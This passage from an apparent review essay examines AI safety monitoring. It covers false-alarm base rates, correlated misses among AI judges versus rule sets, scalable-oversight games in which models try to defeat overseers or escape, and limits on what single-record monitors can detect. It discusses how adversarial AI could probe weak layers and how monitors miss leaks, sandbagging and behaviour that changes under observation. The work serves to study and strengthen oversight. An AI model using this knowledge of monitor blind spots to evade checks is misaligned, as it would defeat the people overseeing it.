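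Security teams have long faced this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalizing it as the base-rate fallacy. When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces an unmanageable number of false alarms. The survey cites one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts had a link to a true attack. The share of correct alarms is much higher for the strict monitor in the example, at 6.5%.

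Human auditors' flags can also be mostly wrong when sabotage is rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors kept to those rates, they would flag about 55 sabotaged and 3,435 honest assignments in every 10,000, so only 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

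One way to choose a threshold is therefore to start from how many sessions reviewers can read. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this as an optimization: the operator picks the threshold with the highest detection rate that keeps the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. In the example, reviewers can read 200 sessions, which leaves room for roughly 190 false alarms among 99,990 harmless sessions, a limit of about 0.19%. The strict monitor produces only half that many, so the company could lower its threshold a little and perhaps catch an eighth harmful session. Some monitors cannot meet such a limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its maximum score to 1% of harmless sessions, every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 1%.

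Much of the sensitive monitor's disadvantage comes from reviewing alarms at random. If the two monitors were one monitor at two thresholds, reviewers who began with the highest scores would find the same 7 harmful sessions among the first 107 alarms, and the lower threshold would have no disadvantage. That works only if the scores distinguish between alarms and the reviewers keep working through the queue. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes public-health reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day, abandoned them, and went back to inspecting data by intuition, guided by things like what they had heard on the news. The assumption that reviewers will steadily read 200 random alarms a day therefore looks optimistic.

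The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent than for sending one of its actions to review. In its tests, a threshold with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per action flagged at least one action in 59% of runs, so halting the agent at every flag would have stopped most runs.

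The company can also use two thresholds, so that software settles the clear cases and people review those in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds the best pair for each level of review capacity, which lets the company compare adding a reviewer with improving the monitor. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the aim is to get the most cases right, people should review the cases closest to 50%. A missed harm is usually much worse than a needless pause, so a safety team would review cases well below 50%.

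### The case against balance

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, 2025) gives several objections to spreading resources over many layers. One is that defenses can differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. Early in the Covid pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines was perhaps a better investment than the combination of masks, distancing, contact tracing and lockdowns. The marginal rule can account for this, because it gives a layer nothing if the first dollar spent there achieves less than the last dollar spent on another layer.

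The rule is harder to apply to small budgets, because returns may rise at first. OscarD suggests that an organization with one researcher to assign may do better to put that person on a single layer. The same reasoning applies well to small AI companies, because a monitor stops nothing unless someone responds to its alarms. A company with one safety engineer might sensibly have that engineer restrict the agent's permissions, and add monitoring once it has the staff. OscarD also warns that extra layers make a stack harder to reason about and add interactions that an attacker can exploit. That seems right, though the post doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

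The strongest objection is that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer for its weakest point, and a capable enough one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Consumer firewalls and antivirus software, even combined, do not protect against a state, so OscarD would prefer one highly secure layer. The argument applies to human intruders and to an AI system that works against its own safeguards. It applies much less to an agent that deletes a database by mistake, because that agent is not looking for weaknesses in the safeguards.

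It also assumes that a highly secure layer is available. OscarD concedes that strong safety arguments are hard to obtain and may contain unnoticed flaws. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not choose between many leaky barriers and one good one, because they want a second barrier even behind one they believe is excellent. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice. That is true, but zeshen's point still holds where nobody can measure the miss rate of the supposedly excellent layer, as is the case for most AI safeguards.

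Nagaraj and Lee reach a starker result, that beyond a certain attacker capability the best amount to spend on detection is zero. In their model, a defender with a budget B spends S on detection and the rest on prevention, which means removing the agent's ability to take a catastrophic action in the first place. The total risk is:

risk = b·e^(−S) + λ(1 + δS)·e^(−2(B − S))

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b and falls as detection spending rises. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ and falls as prevention spending rises. The parameter δ measures how strongly detection drives attackers toward actions that nobody can detect in time. Spending nothing on detection is best once λ reaches b·e^(2B)/(2 + δ).

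With b, B and δ all set to 1, that threshold is 2.46. If the attacker's capability is one and a half times the threshold, putting the whole budget into prevention leaves a risk of 1.50, while an even split leaves 2.65. The threshold exists even without deflection of attackers (δ = 0), though it rises to 3.69. The result comes mainly from the assumption that detection never stops irreversible harm, so every dollar spent on monitoring is a dollar less for prevention, the only measure that does. Prevention does nothing about reversible harm in this model, and reversible harm makes up 1.00 of the 1.50 risk that remains when the whole budget goes to prevention.

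The threshold also rises steeply with the budget. Doubling B from 1 to 2 raises it from 2.46 to 18.2, so a well-funded defender would spend something on detection even against a much more capable attacker. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, and the units are arbitrary, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a real company is on.

The central assumption is nevertheless accurate for some harms, such as the coding agent's deletion of a live database, and in those cases the company should spend its money on withdrawing the permission. The assumption fails for slower harms and for a gate like McCann's, where detection works as prevention. Deflection requires someone who chooses between targets, so it does not apply to accidents. The model also leaves out what a company learns from monitoring, including which permissions to withdraw.

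## An experiment on whether stacked checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October 2026 study by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire, measured how often layered checks miss the same cases. Each check reads an agent's proposed action and decides whether it may run. Yang found that two AI judges often missed the same dangerous actions, while a judge and a set of fixed rules mostly missed different ones.

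### The checks and the test cases

The 174 rules belong to AgentTrust, a program that intercepts each action before an agent carries it out. Each rule looks for a pattern in the action's text. Yang (2026) introduced the program in May in *AgentTrust*, so the October study tests its author's own rules. The four judges are chat models that read the action and rate its risks: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic.

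Every check returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action run, "warn" lets it run with a caution, "block" refuses it, and "review" holds it for a human to decide. Yang reports the main results using two ways of counting missed dangerous actions. The lenient count treats "allow" and "warn" as misses, and the strict count also includes "review".

The 1,119 test actions come from three sets, and "block" is the correct verdict for 560 of them.

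| Set | Actions | To be blocked | Rules' miss rate (lenient) | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | 6.2% | Yang tuned the rules on it |
| Independent | 630 | 344 | 6.1% | Its cases exposed gaps, which new rules then filled |
| External | 189 | 87 | 52.9% | Unfamiliar |
| All | 1,119 | 560 | 13.4% | |

Of the other actions, 379 are harmless and serve to measure false alarms. The remaining 180 deserve only a warning, and Yang left them out of both measures. The judges did not see the short description that came with each action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

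### A second judge or a set of rules

On the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). Both missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), far more than the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%). If their misses were independent of Opus's, both would miss about 8 of the same actions (1.4%), close to the 7 (1.3%) that both missed.

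Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, Haiku caught 30 and the rules caught 52. Haiku missed about 11% of all dangerous actions but 49% of those that Opus missed. The rules missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, close to their usual rate. A company that already used Opus would therefore have gained much more from adding the rules than from adding Haiku, although the rules missed more actions on their own.

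The other pairs showed the same contrast. On the strict count, the correlation φ between the misses of two judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 and was statistically significant for all six pairs. The correlation between the misses of the rules and those of each judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 and was never significant.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the dangerous actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for a different task, deciding how one sentence relates to another. By a different measure of independence, nine judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, and the best single judge did about as well as the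 whole panel or better.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. If this holds for judges of agent actions, upgrading both judges would reduce their joint misses by less than their new accuracy suggests.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate of each one into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers of typical quality would miss the same share of cases. If n independent layers each miss a share g, they jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

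multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate on the lenient count, so g is simply 59/560:

ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = −2.961 / −2.250 ≈ 1.32

So the two judges count as about 1.3 independent judges. For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 7/560, so the score is −4.382 / −2.130 = 2.06. A score slightly above 2 means the two missed the same actions a little less often than they would have if their misses were independent.

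Two layers that overlap completely do not always score 1. If every action missed by the better layer is also missed by the worse one, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's miss rate, and the score is:

floor = ln(lower miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which alone missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. The floor for this list paired with a judge that misses 10.5% is 1.87. A reader who did not know this might mistake a score of 1.87 for near-independence, even though the list would add no protection.

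The scores and floors below use the strict count.

| Stack | Joint misses, lenient | Joint misses, strict | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 43 | 52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 6 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
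| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 10 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, the judge pairs score from 0.08 to 0.33 and the rule pairs from 0.86 to 1.10. All four judges together are equivalent to 1.65 layers. On the strict count, the four judges all miss the same 19 dangerous actions, which is more than the rules and any single judge both miss.

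### Accuracy and added protection

Companies usually test a monitor by itself, but the resulting miss rate is a poor measure of how much the monitor adds to a stack. On the strict count, the rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the four judges missed 13.3% on average. A company with three judges might therefore expect to gain about as much from adding the rules as from adding a fourth judge.

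Yang tested this with each of the four possible trios of judges. Three of the trios each missed between 19 and 25 dangerous actions. The rules caught between 17 and 22 of these, while the remaining judge caught between 0 and 6. The other trio, the three Anthropic judges, missed 32. The rules caught 28 of these, and the remaining judge, GPT-5.5, caught 13. Across all four trios, the rules caught 86 missed actions and the remaining judge caught 22, counting an action once for each trio that missed it.

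Improving the rules had no such benefit. Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, or 16 fewer missed actions. Yet the pack caught nothing that any of the four trios had missed. Most of the improvement came from 15 actions in the external set, and all four judges had already caught every one.

A company with three judges would have gained no protection from the pack, even though a 20% improvement would look like a good reason to buy it. Yang warns against assuming that every new set of rules will duplicate the judges in this way, but this example shows that a lower miss rate need not improve the stack. Conversely, the list of 50 patterns missed most dangerous actions but added 9 catches across the four trios.

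The score for equivalent layers can be misleading here too. In the external set, the new pack reduced the score of the rules and GPT-5.5 from 1.96 to 1.71, but the number of actions that both missed stayed at 7. The score fell because the rules became more accurate on actions that GPT-5.5 already caught. A company should check the joint misses before concluding that a lower score means less protection.

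### Independent but often wrong

The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) in the external set, which covers areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages. At that rate, the rules would let through about half of the dangerous actions a judge misses, even if the two fail independently. A company that relied on the rules' 6.1% miss rate in the independent set would have greatly underestimated how much they miss in the external set, because the 6.1% figure partly reflects rules added in response to cases in the independent set.

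The difference also changes which stack looks better. In the independent set, rules plus a judge significantly outperformed two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the strict count. In the external set, rules plus a judge did so in only one, and 9 of the 12 comparisons changed direction. Yang had planned to present the advantage of rules plus a judge as a main finding but withdrew it as a general claim.

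In *AgentTrust*, a June follow-up to the first AgentTrust report, Yang (2026) offers a plausible reason for the rules' weakness. Yang distinguishes actions that look dangerous from actions whose danger depends on their purpose. A rule can recognize a command that deletes every file, but it has much more trouble with a command that sends data out of the company, because routine reporting and theft may use the same command and differ only in destination or content. When Yang added the cloud pack, the rules' overall accuracy on the external set rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change for databases, software packages or harmless monitoring tasks that look suspicious.

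The rules also raised false alarms on 22.4% of harmless actions in the external set, according to Yang's June report. The judges from OpenAI and Anthropic did so on at most 6.9%. A company that added these rules to a judge for unfamiliar work would gain some protection, but its reviewers would have to handle many more false alarms.

### When a check sends the decision to a human

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges did so between 2 and 17 times, and the rules did so 3 times. Counting "review" as a catch therefore favors GPT-5.5. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on whether it is counted this way.

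| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation (φ) of its misses with those of the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Missed actions it catches when added to the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Anthropic judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

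GPT-5.5 looks exceptionally accurate and fairly independent of the other judges on the lenient count, but it looks ordinary on the strict count, where its misses overlap with theirs. Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is too strong for some of them. On the strict count, GPT-5.5 still has the lowest miss rate, missing 55 actions compared with 61 for Opus, and it still adds 13 catches to those of the Anthropic judges.

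The choice of count can, however, reverse a company's decision between buying more judges and buying a set of rules, even when the verdicts are the same. On the lenient count, all four judges together miss 5 dangerous actions, while the rules paired with Haiku, Opus or Sonnet miss between 7 and 10. On the strict count, the four judges miss 19, and the same three pairs miss between 7 and 14.

The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how many a company's reviewers stop, so neither count is right for every company. Suppose the reviewers stop a share r of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 sends them. GPT-5.5 and the reviewers then let through 8 + 47(1 − r) of the 560 actions. If the reviewers stop 80%, about 17 get through, or 3.1%. If they stop half, about 32 get through, or 5.6%. The lenient count is the case where r is 1, and the strict count is the case where r is 0. Yang's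 study had no human reviewers, so it can't be used to estimate a realistic r.

In AgentTrust, "review" suspends the action until someone decides. An unanswered request therefore delays the agent's work but prevents the harm, unless the company has set requests to be approved automatically after a time. The greater danger is a hurried reviewer who approves almost everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and found that sending them more actions can make the system less safe. Giving a judge full credit for every referral rewards the judge for adding to the reviewers' workload.

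Yang's June report used the lenient count and gave GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 1.1% on the external set, the lowest of any judge. A judge could get a perfect lenient score by sending every action to a human, so comparing published miss rates requires knowing how each source counts referrals.

### How far the results can be trusted

Rule pairs and judge pairs differed greatly, but the figures for the rule pairs are uncertain because joint misses were rare. The 7 actions missed by both the rules and Opus are compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. In the internal set, the rules and a judge never missed the same action, so that set cannot distinguish one rule pair from another. The rule pairs scored higher than the judge pairs in each set, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped unless Yang combined all three sets.

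Yang also did not show that the rules and the judges fail independently. The formal test required that a judge's miss neither double nor halve the odds that the rules miss the same action. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the layers had been perfectly independent. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as useless because the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, even though their misses clearly overlapped. At most, the data show that any overlap between the rules and the judges was too small to detect.

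The cause of the overlap between judges is also unknown. Hard cases alone can make separately built layers fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang rated the difficulty of each action by how many of the other checks missed it, and estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks supplied the rating and how Yang counted "review". The rest might come from something the judges share, such as similar training, or from difficulty that the rating did not capture. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around chat models and likewise found that they did not fail independently, but could not attribute this to particular pairings.

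The remedy depends on why the judges fail together. If the cause is similar training, a judge trained in a very different way might help. If the actions are hard to assess from their text, the judges may need more information, such as the task the user gave the agent.

Yang also tested 558 risky command-line snippets collected by another team, and the advantage of the rules was much smaller on these. On the strict count, the rules missed 431 snippets and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 for pairs of judges. Most of the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's tracked the difficulty of the snippets. The rules were still a better addition to a judge than a second judge was, but a company should not expect their misses to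 be close to independent on work that both the rules and the judges handle poorly.

None of these tests included an adversary who adapted to the checks, so the results are a better guide to an agent's mistakes and to familiar kinds of attack than to a determined opponent.

The pattern was more stable than the judges' miss rates. Yang reran the Anthropic judges with their versions fixed, using an older version of Sonnet. Sonnet's lenient misses fell from 95 to 21, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of the 379 harmless actions. Even so, the judge pairs scored between 1.20 and 1.37 equivalent layers on the strict count, and the rule pairs between 1.88 and 2.18. The version was not the only influence on the error rates, since an earlier run recorded as the same older version of Sonnet, but made under different conditions, produced only 6 false alarms.

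A company may not know which version of a model it is using. When Yang requested Opus 5 for the main experiment, the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that named the model. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the external set but only 32% of those in the internal set, so comparing Opus's performance on the two sets would also have meant comparing two models.

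## Experiments on how strong an overseer must be

Yang's judges all assessed the same fixed set of actions, but a company's agents keep changing, and a reviewer who is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Suppose an engineer could follow everything the old coding agent did, but the new one rewrites forty files in an hour using methods she has never seen. She is as skilled as before, but her oversight is now weaker relative to the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore focuses on the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. A company with capable reviewers can also fall short if it skips reviews to save time or money.

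### Four games between an overseer and its opponent

Researchers on scalable oversight study how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the difference in capability. They had up to 14 language models play four games. Each model played both the overseer and the opponent trying to defeat oversight.

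They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Under the formula, an overseer with the same rating as the agent has a 50% chance of success, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. An unchanged overseer can therefore become inadequate as agents improve. An overseer rated 100 points above the current agent succeeds 64% of the time, but if the next agent is 200 points better at the game, that falls to 36%.

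Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played as well as the game allowed. A simple counting game showed all three phases. The four oversight games showed different trends.

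| Game | Overseer's task | Overseers' skill as general rating rose | Opponents' skill as general rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help four other players identify a hidden opponent | Rose faster | Rose |
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | Rose | Stayed flat |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden malicious fault | Barely rose | Rose steeply |
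| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulation | Rose | Stayed mostly flat |

A company would want its own oversight to resemble Debate, where a better judge helps and a better debater does little harm. The steep rise in Backdoor Code partly overstates how much worse that game is. More capable models won more often because they more often produced a malicious program that worked. Among the programs that worked, those from stronger models were no harder for overseers to detect.

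### Oversight in successive steps

Oversight might work better without a large gap in strength between the overseer and the model it oversees. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The success rates of the steps multiply, as they do for a monitor and the engineer who answers its alarms.

In the simplest version of Engels and colleagues' model, each point of general rating adds one point of skill in both roles. Let g be the total gap in general rating, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent. Then:

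chance that all steps succeed = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and the game gives overseers an 800-point advantage.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 90.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 | 98.4% | 85% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each additional step is another chance to fail. In this example, five steps work best. If overseers had no advantage in the game, a single step would succeed about 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when the game favors the overseer.

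Engels and colleagues applied a version of this model to the trends from their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. With a final model 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. In their blog post about the study, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. Debate is an exception because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its 51.7% is barely better than chance.

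These rates are extrapolations. The strongest model in the experiments was only 274 points above the weakest, so nobody observed an overseer facing a gap of 400. The calculation assumes that the trends continue in straight lines beyond the tested models. It also assumes the steps are independent, but a model with an undetected flaw might pass it on to the models it later oversees.

The calculation's biggest assumption is that an opponent becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has lost. Villagers who win a game of Mafia have found their opponent, but their win is no reason to put that opponent in charge of the next game. The experiments tested single steps, and the models acted as opponents because they were instructed to. The calculation shows what a plan for nested oversight would have to establish, but a company should not use 13.5% or 51.7% as the success rate of a real reviewer.

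Small failure rates also compound if a company repeats the process, as in McCann's calculation for coverage gaps. If each round has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 69 rounds.

### Later evidence on debate

No one seems to have directly replicated the four games, and the strongest model in them was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Other studies have examined Debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had already found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied training in which the judge's verdict serves as the reward, and concluded that debate helps.

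*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI overseers. It controls for what judges believed before the debate, because the debate would otherwise look useful if the judge already knew the answer. Engels and colleagues report no such control, so some of the improvement they found among stronger judges may reflect better knowledge of the questions, which would not help with a question the judge could not answer alone.

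Even a good result in these experiments would not show that oversight protocols are used in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### When one record cannot contain the answer

Engels and colleagues measured an overseer's strength by its capability, but a capable overseer can still fail because it has the wrong evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied properties that depend on a comparison between two runs of a system. Suppose a customer-service assistant gives a user a delivery address. If it took the address from another customer's file, it has leaked private data, but the address may look ordinary. A monitor can find the leak only if it has the correct address or can check whether the answer changes when the other customer's data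 changes.

Xu calculated the best result that any monitor could achieve from a single record. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless records that the monitor approves. Guessing scores 50%. The limit is:

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records of harmless and harmful runs are. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. Under the formula, a monitor can get 50% by guessing, and the evidence can add at most half of TV. Suppose 40% of leaks are obvious and the rest look exactly like normal answers, so TV is 0.4. The best monitor flags only the obvious leaks, so it detects 40% of leaks and approves 100% of harmless records, which averages 70%.

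When TV was 0, no monitor could do better than guessing, and all nine AI monitors scored at about that level. They did little better when TV was 1, where the evidence was conclusive because every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested category scored 100%, but the monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not score noticeably higher, though with nine models the test could have missed a moderate effect.

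Much of the shortfall came from missing instructions about what to check. Xu added an instruction for seven of the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The same instruction made no real difference when TV was 0. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points, so limited capability may still account for some of them.

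### Information and procedure

Xu also tested whether monitors needed more information, a procedure for using it, or both. Some received a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed. Others received the user's true value. The procedure was to compare the values and block the answer if they differed.

| Monitor's information | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
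| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors given one record and the rule had to guess the value from the second run, and they were correct only 1.2% of the time. Usually they repeated the value they had been shown. Asking a monitor to think harder therefore doesn't replace running the system again. But several monitors that had the true value still failed to use it properly until Xu told them to compare the two values.

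A monitoring procedure that works for one harm may not work for another. When monitors compared only the value the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks of that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of harmless answers. Xu also tried the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. A second run and a comparison rule gave an average score of 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. A company would have to test each monitor on each property it must judge.

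Most of these records were synthetic, although the main pattern also appeared in records from a real software bug. Xu suggests the same limit applies to deliberate underperformance on tests and to models that behave differently when observed, but tested neither. A system that detects that the second run is a test might also behave differently during it.

Xu's work includes an accidental example of weak oversight. Two advanced AI judges approved all 40 categories in an earlier version of the benchmark. A simple statistical test showed that the leaked value was the larger, higher-ranked or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could do well without understanding the leak. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The judges' agreement was weak support for the benchmark's quality, which fits Yang's evidence that AI judges often make the same mistakes.

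### What human overseers need

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out similar requirements for human overseers. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in fields including computer science, psychology and law. They define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Someone has to assign the role of overseer and train the person who fills it.

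Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available in time, and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. The engineer reviewing the coding agent may fail to catch a dangerous change because the log omits the changed file, because the change is on page 90, or because she does not understand why it is dangerous.

An overseer can intervene only if they are able to act, which requires skill, willingness and authority, and if the circumstances allow a suitable action. An engineer may have permission to stop the agent but no way to do so without taking down a service that customers depend on. Gaube and colleagues therefore provide a template in which an organization records each overseer's abilities, authority and tasks, and how they will monitor the system, assess risks, decide when to act, and intervene.

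The template helped identify a gap in a hiring example, where two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that people can use the template to examine their arrangements, but not that using it prevents more harm.

Experiments with human judges support the emphasis on information and interpretation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies in which people questioned a single AI adviser that sometimes argued for a wrong answer. Participants made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.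 Neither of the two simple oversight protocols they tested had an overall advantage.

Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic. A named overseer may seem to be in control while lacking the means to prevent harm, and may then take the blame when something goes wrong. This can happen unintentionally under ordinary working conditions, because people are poor at watching passively for long periods, productivity targets can reward quick approval, and reviewers who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to check it. Real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which Gaube and colleagues suggest may need containment in place before deployment.

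### Why more coverage cannot repair weak oversight

Wider coverage gives an overseer more records to judge, but it does not add evidence that the individual records lack. Suppose the customer-service assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, 20 of which contain leaks that look exactly like normal answers. A monitor that judges each conversation separately and flags 5% of the harmless ones will, on average, also flag 5% of the leaks. If it reads all 1,000, it will catch an average of one leak a day and raise 49 false alarms.

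Now suppose the company examines only half the conversations but gives the monitor a second run and a comparison rule. If the monitor then detects 90% of leaks and flags 10% of harmless conversations, rates consistent with Xu's average of 90.0%, it finds 9 leaks and again raises 49 false alarms. The company needs 500 extra runs, but the reviewers read only eight more alarms. Running the first monitor on all the conversations instead of half would have found half a leak more per day.

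The engineer who reads the alarms also needs to see the second run. With only the original conversation, she cannot tell the 9 leaks from the 49 false alarms and may dismiss them all. She also needs the authority to withhold an answer, because without it she cannot stop a leak she recognizes, regardless of coverage.

Companies that can't rerun requests, or find it too expensive, should assume the monitor will catch almost none of these leaks and rely on access controls that keep the assistant out of other customers' files.

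## Hazard analysis of a whole safety stack

An engineer with good judgment, the right evidence and the authority to act can still stop an agent too late if the alarm reaches her late. Safety engineers look for such failures by studying how the parts of a system control each other. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three of their methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical, generic AI company. They based the company on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on laws in California and the EU, and they do not claim that any real developer has exactly these controls.

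The company's stack is fairly strong, with access controls, containment for at least some agents, AI monitors, human review of code before it enters the shared codebase, and staff who respond to incidents. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They did not try to calculate a probability, because multiplying miss rates requires a known sequence of steps and a rate for each. There is no agreed sequence for loss of control, and there are no catastrophic cases to estimate the rates from. They also did not use fault trees, which trace an accident back to the parts that broke, because a stack can fail while every part works as designed.

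### What the three methods look for

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) tests whether a design is complete on paper. Fleming (2015) created it for aerospace in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* and demonstrated it on a concept the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The analyst checks a description of who controls what to confirm that each control has someone to exercise it, that this person has information to act on, and that the controls don't conflict with each other.

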